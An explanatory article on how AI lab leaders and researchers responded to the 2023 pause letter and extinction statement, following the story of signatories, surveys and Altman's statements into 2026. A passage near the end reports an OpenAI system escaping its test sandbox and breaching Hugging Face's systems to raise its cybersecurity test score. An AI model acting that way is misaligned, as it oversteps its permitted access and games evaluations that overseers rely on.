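# How AI Developers and Researchers Responded to the 2023 Pause Letter and Extinction Statement

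## The two documents and who signed them

In the spring of 2023 two nonprofits published short warnings about artificial intelligence and collected signatures for them. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, asked all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the first document but signed the second. By December 2026 several leaders who had refused the pause were calling for slower development.

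A lab, in this context, is a company or company division that trains its own leading AI models. Most labs are commercial firms.

### Terms

A training run produces a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model handles its training data well. Release and everyday use come later and are separate decisions for the company. ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. OpenAI then spent six months testing the finished model before releasing it. A halt to training would therefore have left every existing chatbot running and delayed products that were still many months from release.

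Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, so researchers often use training compute as a rough stand-in. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability of its time. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, gives GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as examples.

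Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task, though definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute meant systems that rival the best humans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* (2026) says AGI is usually measured against the typical human brain, and notes that the industry still has no agreed definition.

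Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers try to instil those goals during training, but David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that they know how to do so only approximately. He fears that even a small error could be fatal in a system much smarter than people.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the announcement, reproduced in Willison (2023), the company described the model as less capable than humans in many real-world situations but at human level on various professional and academic tests. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later, 22 March, but most people first saw it on 28 or 29 March.

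The pause letter claimed that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It raised questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle them. It proposed developing powerful AI only with well-justified confidence that its effects would be good and its risks manageable, and requiring more confidence when the possible effects were larger.

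OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. The pause letter quoted this passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The pause letter asked for more than OpenAI had suggested, though it cleverly used OpenAI's own statement to make the dispute look like one about timing only. OpenAI had said that outside review and a limit on the *rate of growth* of compute "may" be important, and gave no date. A lab could accept both ideas and still train larger models every year, only more slowly and with outside review. The letter called for a full stop of at least six months to the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4.

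The drafters attached conditions. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, under audit by outsiders, that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside this the drafters wanted lawmakers and developers to speed up work on a list of governance measures:

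- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

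The letter set a deadline only for the pause, and the governance work it listed would take years. The Future of Life Institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. They believed the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them at once would remove that pressure. As a precedent they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

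According to the same FAQ, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it when someone asked them to sign. A signature is therefore stronger evidence that a person was willing to endorse the finished text than that they held every view in it. The institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". Some of them did not even expect a pause to happen.

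The institute's staff also explained in the FAQ that systems already on the market could stay there and that research and development below the GPT-4 line could continue. They said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, they suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of compute, but they gave no figure. OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's technical details secret, so a rival lab could not have worked out the figure with any precision either.

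The letter attracted fake signatures in its first days. Journalists had received it in advance on condition that they held their stories, but someone shared it on social media early, while pranksters could still sign other people's names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the fake signatories. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell reports that Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. Aguirre said the institute had removed them and tightened its checks, but Altman's name then turned up again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up, and stated that it had directly verified the names near the top.

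Forged names near the top of the list damaged the letter, because its force depended on who had signed it. Altman's was the most damaging, since he would have been asking his own company to stop. The damage was temporary, though. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute's own counter showed 31,810 by August 2026.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the second document, appeared on 30 May 2023. Its full text is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

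The idea of a single sentence came from Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge. He told the Canadian committee that for most of his career extinction had been a taboo subject among AI researchers, who feared for their jobs if they raised it. In the text above the sentence, the center wrote that it wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. A researcher who suspects that half of their colleagues are worried may still keep quiet, but has much less to lose by speaking once there is a public list of names to point to.

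A long text would have hindered that purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. The single sentence was meant to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger and about the remedy. Hendrycks also told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details", as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The center seems to have learned this from the pause letter in March.

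The extinction statement fit a wide range of views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, told Fast Company that it sounds equally true to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone by default. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". A signature therefore reveals very little about how likely the signatory thought extinction was, or how soon it might happen.

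Hendrycks's team also recruited differently. According to Roose, the center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks. It then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes how staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact. At release, the statement had more than 350 signatories, about a third as many as the pause letter had by its second day, but it had far more from the companies building the technology.

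### A request and a ranking

People who signed the pause letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause training runs beyond GPT-4 for at least six months. In principle, an outsider could check whether a lab had complied. The extinction statement compares risks and contains no instruction to anyone, so no lab could comply with it or violate it.

Neither position follows from the other. Someone who accepts the extinction statement's comparison must accept four more premises to support the pause: that halting large training runs lowers the risk of extinction, that labs or governments could bring about a halt, that six months is long enough to achieve something, and that the side effects would not outweigh the benefit. Most of the serious arguments against the pause letter from people who shared its drafters' fears are about one of these premises rather than the risk itself.

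Signing the pause letter also did not imply agreement with the May extinction statement. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and someone worried only about propaganda and lost jobs could have signed it in good conscience, then declined to sign the May statement because they considered extinction from AI science fiction.

So a lab leader who refused to sign the first document but signed the second was not contradicting himself. Meyer offers the less charitable reading that the lack of detail suited companies unwilling to limit their future options. The lab leaders' motives need separate examination, and logic alone supports only a narrower criticism. "Global priority" does mean something, and someone who ranks a danger with nuclear war while helping to create it can fairly be asked what they propose to do about it, if not pause.

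### Who signed which

The table covers eleven people whose views carried weight in the debate. Their positions are those of spring 2023.

| Person | Position | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal; head of the research institute Mila | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, UC Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook | Signed | Signed |
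| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive, Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla | Signed | Did not sign |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto; at Google until that spring | Did not sign | Signed |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder, Microsoft | Did not sign (forged signature removed) | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Did not sign (forged signature removed) | Signed |
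| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Did not sign (forged signature removed) | Did not sign |
| Andrew Ng | AI researcher and entrepreneur, Stanford University | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, as Fortune (2023) noted when he left Google, though some later accounts list him as a signatory. The mistake is easy to make because within weeks of the letter he had become the most famous person warning about AI, and his name is first on the May list. According to Meyer, Hinton did not sign in March because he was avoiding criticism of any company while Google still employed him. If that is right, his missing signature is not evidence of what he thought about the danger, and the same caution applies to other employees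 of the labs.

The three chief executives whose companies had the most to lose from a pause all signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran a smaller lab called Conjecture, did sign the letter. Neither of their companies was a leading contender to train the next model beyond GPT-4, so a pause would have affected them much less than OpenAI. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and one Google developer among the early signatories, but nobody from OpenAI.

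Musk is the only one of the eleven who signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Two co-founders of xAI, the AI company he started that year, did sign the statement. The center noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed it, and Meyer reported that nobody from Meta had. The center's list later included a research scientist at Meta AI and a marketing science director, but LeCun never signed.

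## Signatories who did not expect a pause

Two MIT students asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Almost none had expected the labs to pause, and some thought asking for a pause was a mistake. Elon Musk said in June 2023 that he had not expected a pause either, and the president of the Future of Life Institute said the same in September.

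### A survey of early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a spring 2023 course and included a disclaimer that it had not been peer reviewed. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, later published a short version.

The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, because they thought mail from an MIT address would reach them. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke directly with 21 signatories, including retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

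People without half an hour for an interview could fill in one of two online forms. Both forms had ten statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these:

- The letter reflected the respondent's own thoughts.
- Signatories are largely unified in their view of AI.
- An AI moratorium is necessary.
- An AI moratorium will happen.
- AGI is likely within a lifetime.
- AI is likely to do mankind more good than harm.
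- Unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI.

The longer form also included questions about why people had signed, what outcome they had wanted and what should happen next. It was a good idea to ask separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, because a signature alone doesn't show what the signer thought about either.

The students acknowledged that their sample was small and skewed. They surveyed only signatories, so the answers cannot show how signatories differed from colleagues who had the same worries but refused to sign. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not reply. The institute had personally approached many of the early signatories, who may have had little in common with the tens of thousands who signed later.

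The timing of the interviews is a subtler problem. Nearly all of them took place between 20 April and 8 May, about a month after the letter came out. No leading lab had agreed to stop by then, so signatories who had hoped for a pause in March may have misremembered themselves as sceptical.

So the study cannot establish what share of all signatories expected a pause, but its few named cases are enough to show that some well-informed people signed without expecting one.

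### What the respondents believed

Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who runs a British research firm, neither expected nor hoped for a six-month pause, and doubted that any other signatory expected one. He did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

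Others did want the pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, called stepping back "a particularly wise decision". But nobody the students spoke to was confident that the pause would happen.

According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority also did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Neither form asked about extinction, so this finding rests on interviews and written comments. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and worried more about polarisation and convincing phishing emails. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs, and several feared misinformation or the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception, arguing that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

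Some of the concerns did not fit neatly into either camp. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), described a problem that underlies many arguments about extinction. A designer specifies an objective and the system finds whatever best satisfies it, but nobody knows beforehand what that will be. Barto also complained that AI developers do not follow ordinary engineering standards. He said that a civil engineer does not simply build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out.

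Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, worried most about military uses. He had long supported open-source software but had become uneasy about open-sourcing powerful models.

Every respondent agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market. Vardi and Isola both raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which in the long run would restrict the labs far more than a six-month pause. Vardi rejected most of the letter but was still very worried about AI.

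### The audiences they hoped to reach

Some signatories who did not expect a pause thought signing might influence AI developers. Isola attributed the race more to competition than to anyone's bad intentions, and Reiner thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". A manager who wants to delay a product can point to a thousand experts who want the same. Perilli doubted that this would work on people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI.

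Other signatories were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Perilli saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

The third audience was the public. Baeza-Yates had objections but signed because the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the market.

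Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, later described his own aim in similar terms, telling Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said he had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". This is hard to square with the institute's FAQ from March, in which it mainly hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate. Tegmark may have hoped for a later pause, or he may have adjusted his account once it was clear there would be none.

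### Musk, Mostaque and Bengio

Musk told a technology conference in France on 16 June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". He had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one, Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023). He again called for strong regulation at the event.

Musk's conduct is harder to reconcile with his signature. By 19 July, less than four months after the date on the letter, Fortune (2023) had described his company xAI as launched. Musk said its purpose was to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction.

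In April 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015, defence lawyer William Savitt asked him why he had signed the letter without disclosing xAI. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

One account says that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, while *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* says that he signed "even as he was launching" it. The order matters because, if xAI already existed, Musk was asking competitors to stop while he prepared to compete with them. If he founded it afterwards, he may have decided that he would rather take part, since nobody was going to stop.

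A pause would have suited Musk in either case. The letter allowed work below the level of GPT-4 to continue, so a newcomer could have spent the six months catching up while OpenAI paused. Musk may not have signed for this reason, since he had warned about AI for years. But his signature is weak evidence that he would have accepted a pause that hurt his own interests.

According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk also testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. When Savitt asked whether this concern applied to xAI, Musk conceded that it was a general issue.

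Semafor reported that Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said when he signed that he did not agree with everything in the letter. He nevertheless considered the speed of the race "not safe" for a technology whose own creators saw it as a possible existential risk. A pause would have affected Stability little, so we can't tell from his signature how much he would have given up for one. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned the following March, after quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff. He said he would work on the concentration of power in AI, which also worried several of the students' interviewees.

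Yoshua Bengio, who gave the fullest explanation of the three, changed his mind because of ChatGPT. He recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language. Before that, it had never occurred to him that some knowledge might be dangerous.

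In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Machines could now pass for people in conversation, and he feared their use for political manipulation. He also thought that competition since ChatGPT had given less cautious companies an advantage, and suspected that many people inside the labs wanted regulation to remove it.

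Asked whether the letter would persuade the technology giants to slow down, Yoshua Bengio answered, "Even if the hope is slim, it is worth starting a discussion". He compared the effort to climate policy, where poor results so far are no reason to give up. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reported that he said at the institute's press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere".

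Bengio also said that signing the pause letter did not commit him to the other signatories' opinions, and he disagreed with much of what people had written about existential risk. He argued that harm to people alive today was more tangible and that distant risks were more uncertain. By his own account that spring, extinction was not his main fear when he signed in March, yet by the end of May he had also signed the extinction statement.

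### What a signature proves

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the students that a signatory signs such a document if "on average the sentiment is aligned" with their own view. The safest inference about the pause letter's signatories is that they thought AI was advancing too fast and wanted other people to know it.

Someone can sincerely ask for a pause without expecting one, just as people vote for candidates who are sure to lose. Bengio did so when he signed the letter, and Musk may have too.

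Baeza-Yates and Perilli are more troublesome cases because they signed the letter without wanting the pause it asked for. A reader who saw their names would naturally have assumed that they supported one. Both men explained their reasons when the students asked, but the public list did not include signatories' reasons. The list was therefore better evidence that experts were alarmed than that they supported a pause.

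### Reid Hoffman's objection

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, thought the letter did harm. According to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*, he suggested in a CNBC interview soon after the letter appeared that the call for a slowdown concealed self-interest. In September he accused the people who wrote it of "virtue signaling", which usually means taking a stand mainly to look good. He told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that they were claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. He said that it "hurts the cause" and that they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

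Hoffman had invested early in OpenAI and co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company that had raised $1.3 billion in June from backers including Microsoft and Nvidia. *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he wanted AI development to speed up. He argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer, and that nobody had waited for seat belts before driving cars. His investments are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

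The survey cannot establish why people signed. Respondents said they wanted to influence developers, governments and the public, but few people would tell a student that they had signed to look good. Most academics risked little by signing, but Bengio had to publicly revise his view of the field he had helped build, so he seems unlikely to have done it for approval.

Axios credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and noted that the White House had since obtained safety commitments from technology companies. Tegmark pointed to Senate hearings and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Public attention grew, but it is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because GPT-4 had come out only days before and ChatGPT was already making people nervous.

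As for lost credibility, the pause letter evidently did not discourage developers from warning publicly about AI, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement two months later. But that statement contained no request to developers, so Hoffman could still be right that the pause letter made them less willing to listen to a request to stop.

Calling for a pause to get attention, when few signatories expected one, had another drawback. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the students that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Musk gave them one more reason for distrust when he announced that he had never thought anyone would agree to pause.

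## OpenAI: Sam Altman's reply to the pause letter

Sam Altman gave his main public answer to the pause letter on 13 April 2023, by video link at an event on AI in business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI had not commented when the letter first made news, Fortune noted, and Altman had said little about it since. At MIT he agreed with part of the letter, complained that it was technically vague, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 anyway. None of his reported remarks ruled out a pause at some other time.

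### What Altman said at MIT

Altman began by saying there were "parts of the thrust that I really agree with", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had studied for more than six months between training and release. He added that the bar for safety had to rise as systems became more capable.

The letter called for a six-month pause in training stronger models, but Altman was describing a six-month delay in releasing a model that OpenAI had already trained, so his example does not really answer the letter. The two periods are easy to confuse, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* wrongly reported that OpenAI had spent the delay training GPT-4. The difference between pausing training and delaying release matters because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone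 steals it or if it misbehaves during testing.

Altman's best-known criticism was that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". That was fair, since the Future of Life Institute never named a threshold of training compute. But OpenAI had made a threshold hard to set by keeping details of GPT-4 secret, citing competition and safety. Altman knew the model's training compute and could have proposed a threshold himself, but he is not reported to have done so.

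When Altman signed the extinction statement in May, Fortune (2023) remarked that its 22 words hardly contained more nuance than the pause letter. The criticism is a little unfair, because the statement does not ask anyone to stop anything and so does not need to specify a threshold for stopping.

Altman also objected that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. The published text does not mention GPT-5, so he was mocking a claim that the drafters had already dropped. The claim had some basis, since Morgan Stanley had concluded in February from Nvidia's graphics card sales that GPT-5 was in training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). But sales figures are poor evidence of what a customer runs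 on its chips, and Altman was in a far better position to know what OpenAI was training.

Altman also objected that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 with "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter left out. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which OpenAI had announced in March. Plugins let GPT-4 look up outside information, run code and take actions on a user's behalf, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) explained.

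Altman had found a real gap in the letter, since a lab could have followed it exactly while giving an existing model new ways to act in the world. But this is a reason to want a broader pause. OpenAI was itself adding such abilities through plugins, and Altman did not offer to hold them back. Gizmodo read his remark as an admission that OpenAI was releasing changes it had not made fully safe.

Altman defended releasing "deeply imperfect" systems to the public so that people could learn their benefits and dangers from experience. He said caution and more rigorous safety work were important, but he did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

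### Principle or timing?

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a short post published eight days before the MIT event, did not mention the pause letter but took much the same position as Altman. OpenAI wrote that regulation was needed, that the release of future models might have to be delayed longer than GPT-4's six months, and that governments and developers would have to govern AI globally "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

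In the post, OpenAI also made two arguments that count against a halt to training. The first was that developers have to learn from real use because they cannot predict in the lab all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The second was that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, which follow instructions better and are easier to steer. If so, a lab that stops building stronger models also slows its safety research.

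The second argument is reasonable in general but weak for the spring of 2023. OpenAI's most capable model had been available for only a few weeks, and Altman himself said that the company's work on top of it raised many safety problems that still needed attention. Those problems would have given researchers enough to study for six months.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the pause letter quoted, OpenAI had suggested more than independent review before training. It had also written that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and it promised to act as if the risks were existential.

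OpenAI had accepted in writing that labs might one day have to slow down together, and Altman did not retract that at MIT. He disagreed with the letter's drafters largely about timing, but also about who should decide. OpenAI tied its caution to its own judgement of how capable its models had become, whereas the drafters wanted a fixed limit, outside verification and, if the labs refused, a government moratorium.

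OpenAI had never described a critical juncture, so nobody outside the company could tell whether one had arrived. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, imagining ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. The comparison is harsh, given that OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for half a year at some commercial cost, but that again delayed only a release. Neither the April post nor Altman's reported remarks addressed independent review *before* training, the suggestion quoted in the pause letter.

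### Six months without GPT-5

On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, and in June he said "We are nowhere close to it", The Decoder reported. The Senate statement carries more weight than his earlier remark at MIT because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but OpenAI could still change its plans.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
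| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter |
| 13 April 2023 | Altman says OpenAI is not training GPT-5 |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman tells the Senate that OpenAI has no plans to train GPT-5 within six months |
| 22 September 2023 | Six months after the date on the letter |
| November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, then says it has begun training its next frontier model |
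| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model |
| February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |

In late May 2024, 14 months after the pause letter, OpenAI first confirmed that it was training a successor to GPT-4, a frontier model that ITPro described as the next step on the company's "path to AGI". OpenAI did not say what it would call the model, and the training run may have produced GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Either way, nothing in the public record contradicts what Altman said in 2023.

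OpenAI had not agreed to the letter's terms, and its gap between large models did not fully meet them. No outsider verified the gap, and it did not bind rivals such as Google, which was building Gemini.

Even the narrow claim is uncertain, because the letter asked labs not to train any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. OpenAI described GPT-4 Turbo as more capable than GPT-4, and the model's knowledge of world events ran to April 2023, so at least some of its training must have taken place after the letter came out. Whether that was a breach depends on a threshold that nobody had set, which lends some support to Altman's complaint about technical nuance.

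OpenAI's less visible progress on reasoning models that year mattered more. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of these models. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

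This happened during, or very close to, the six months of the proposed pause. A pause would probably not have prevented it, because an early experiment on an existing model might well have stayed below the letter's GPT-4 threshold. A lab fully complying with the letter could therefore have made the discovery that led to o1-preview and to the much stronger reasoning models of 2026.

Altman had hinted at something like this in April 2023, when he said "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways (Meyer, 2023). If he was right, a limit on the size of training runs would have restricted the wrong thing. But he was only partly right. Looking back over several years, Pachocki still attributed progress mainly to growing computing power and saw new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. A longer limit on compute might have slowed the scaling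 of reasoning models even if it had not prevented their invention.

If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI had no GPT-5 training run to cancel and no product to withdraw for a pause. A pause that bound every lab would even have protected OpenAI's lead over Google.

The larger disadvantages of agreeing to the pause were less direct. OpenAI would have lost the freedom to change its plans, and it might have had to show outsiders how much compute it was using. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so the company could not have known when it would end. OpenAI would also have conceded that people outside a lab may tell it when to stop training. Any of these could explain why Altman declined to promise something he apparently intended to do anyway. That OpenAI was not training GPT-5 is poor evidence of restraint, since it gave up nothing it had planned.

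### Altman on pace in 2026

By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki had called in a memo for an international organisation that would let the world coordinate, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", Gizmodo reported. The proposal was close to what OpenAI had written about critical junctures in 2023, but added an institution.

Then, in July, an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It did so to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model, Semafor reported. He also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to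 give society time to prepare.

The incident exposed the weakness in Altman's MIT answer. Six months of testing before release protects the public only if the model stays inside the company during the testing.

Altman still did not join the most prominent appeal of that summer. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) named Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the prominent signatories, but not Altman. OpenAI did back the petition as a company. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides of the debate.

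In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also slowed development of a model called Astra over cybersecurity concerns. Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In an interview with TIME that month, he conceded that OpenAI had made "some missteps as a company", as ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported. The pause was far shorter than the one the drafters had wanted in 2023 and applied only to OpenAI, but it did interrupt work already under way.

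Altman went further on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks.

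The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the day before Amodei's essay that Altman had told a company-wide meeting OpenAI was open to slowing down, so he was not simply following Amodei. Public pressure may have played a part, because concern about AI safety had surged that week and OpenAI was preparing to go public. But his podcast remark and the August pause came earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, which he later called OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

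Two days after endorsing Amodei's call, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it began. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* that the company now wrote "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expected to "significantly increase capability". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Altman added that the industry's older safety frameworks had dealt mainly with the release of finished models and had not covered their development.

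At MIT, Altman had answered a request about training by describing how carefully OpenAI handled a release. He now accepted that training needed its own safeguards, saying in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible safety case. This is much closer to what the letter's drafters had asked for, though they wanted outsiders to audit the labs' safety work. A safety case that a lab both writes and approves is a weaker check than an outside audit. How much the new evaluators strengthen it will depend on whether anyone has to act on their findings.

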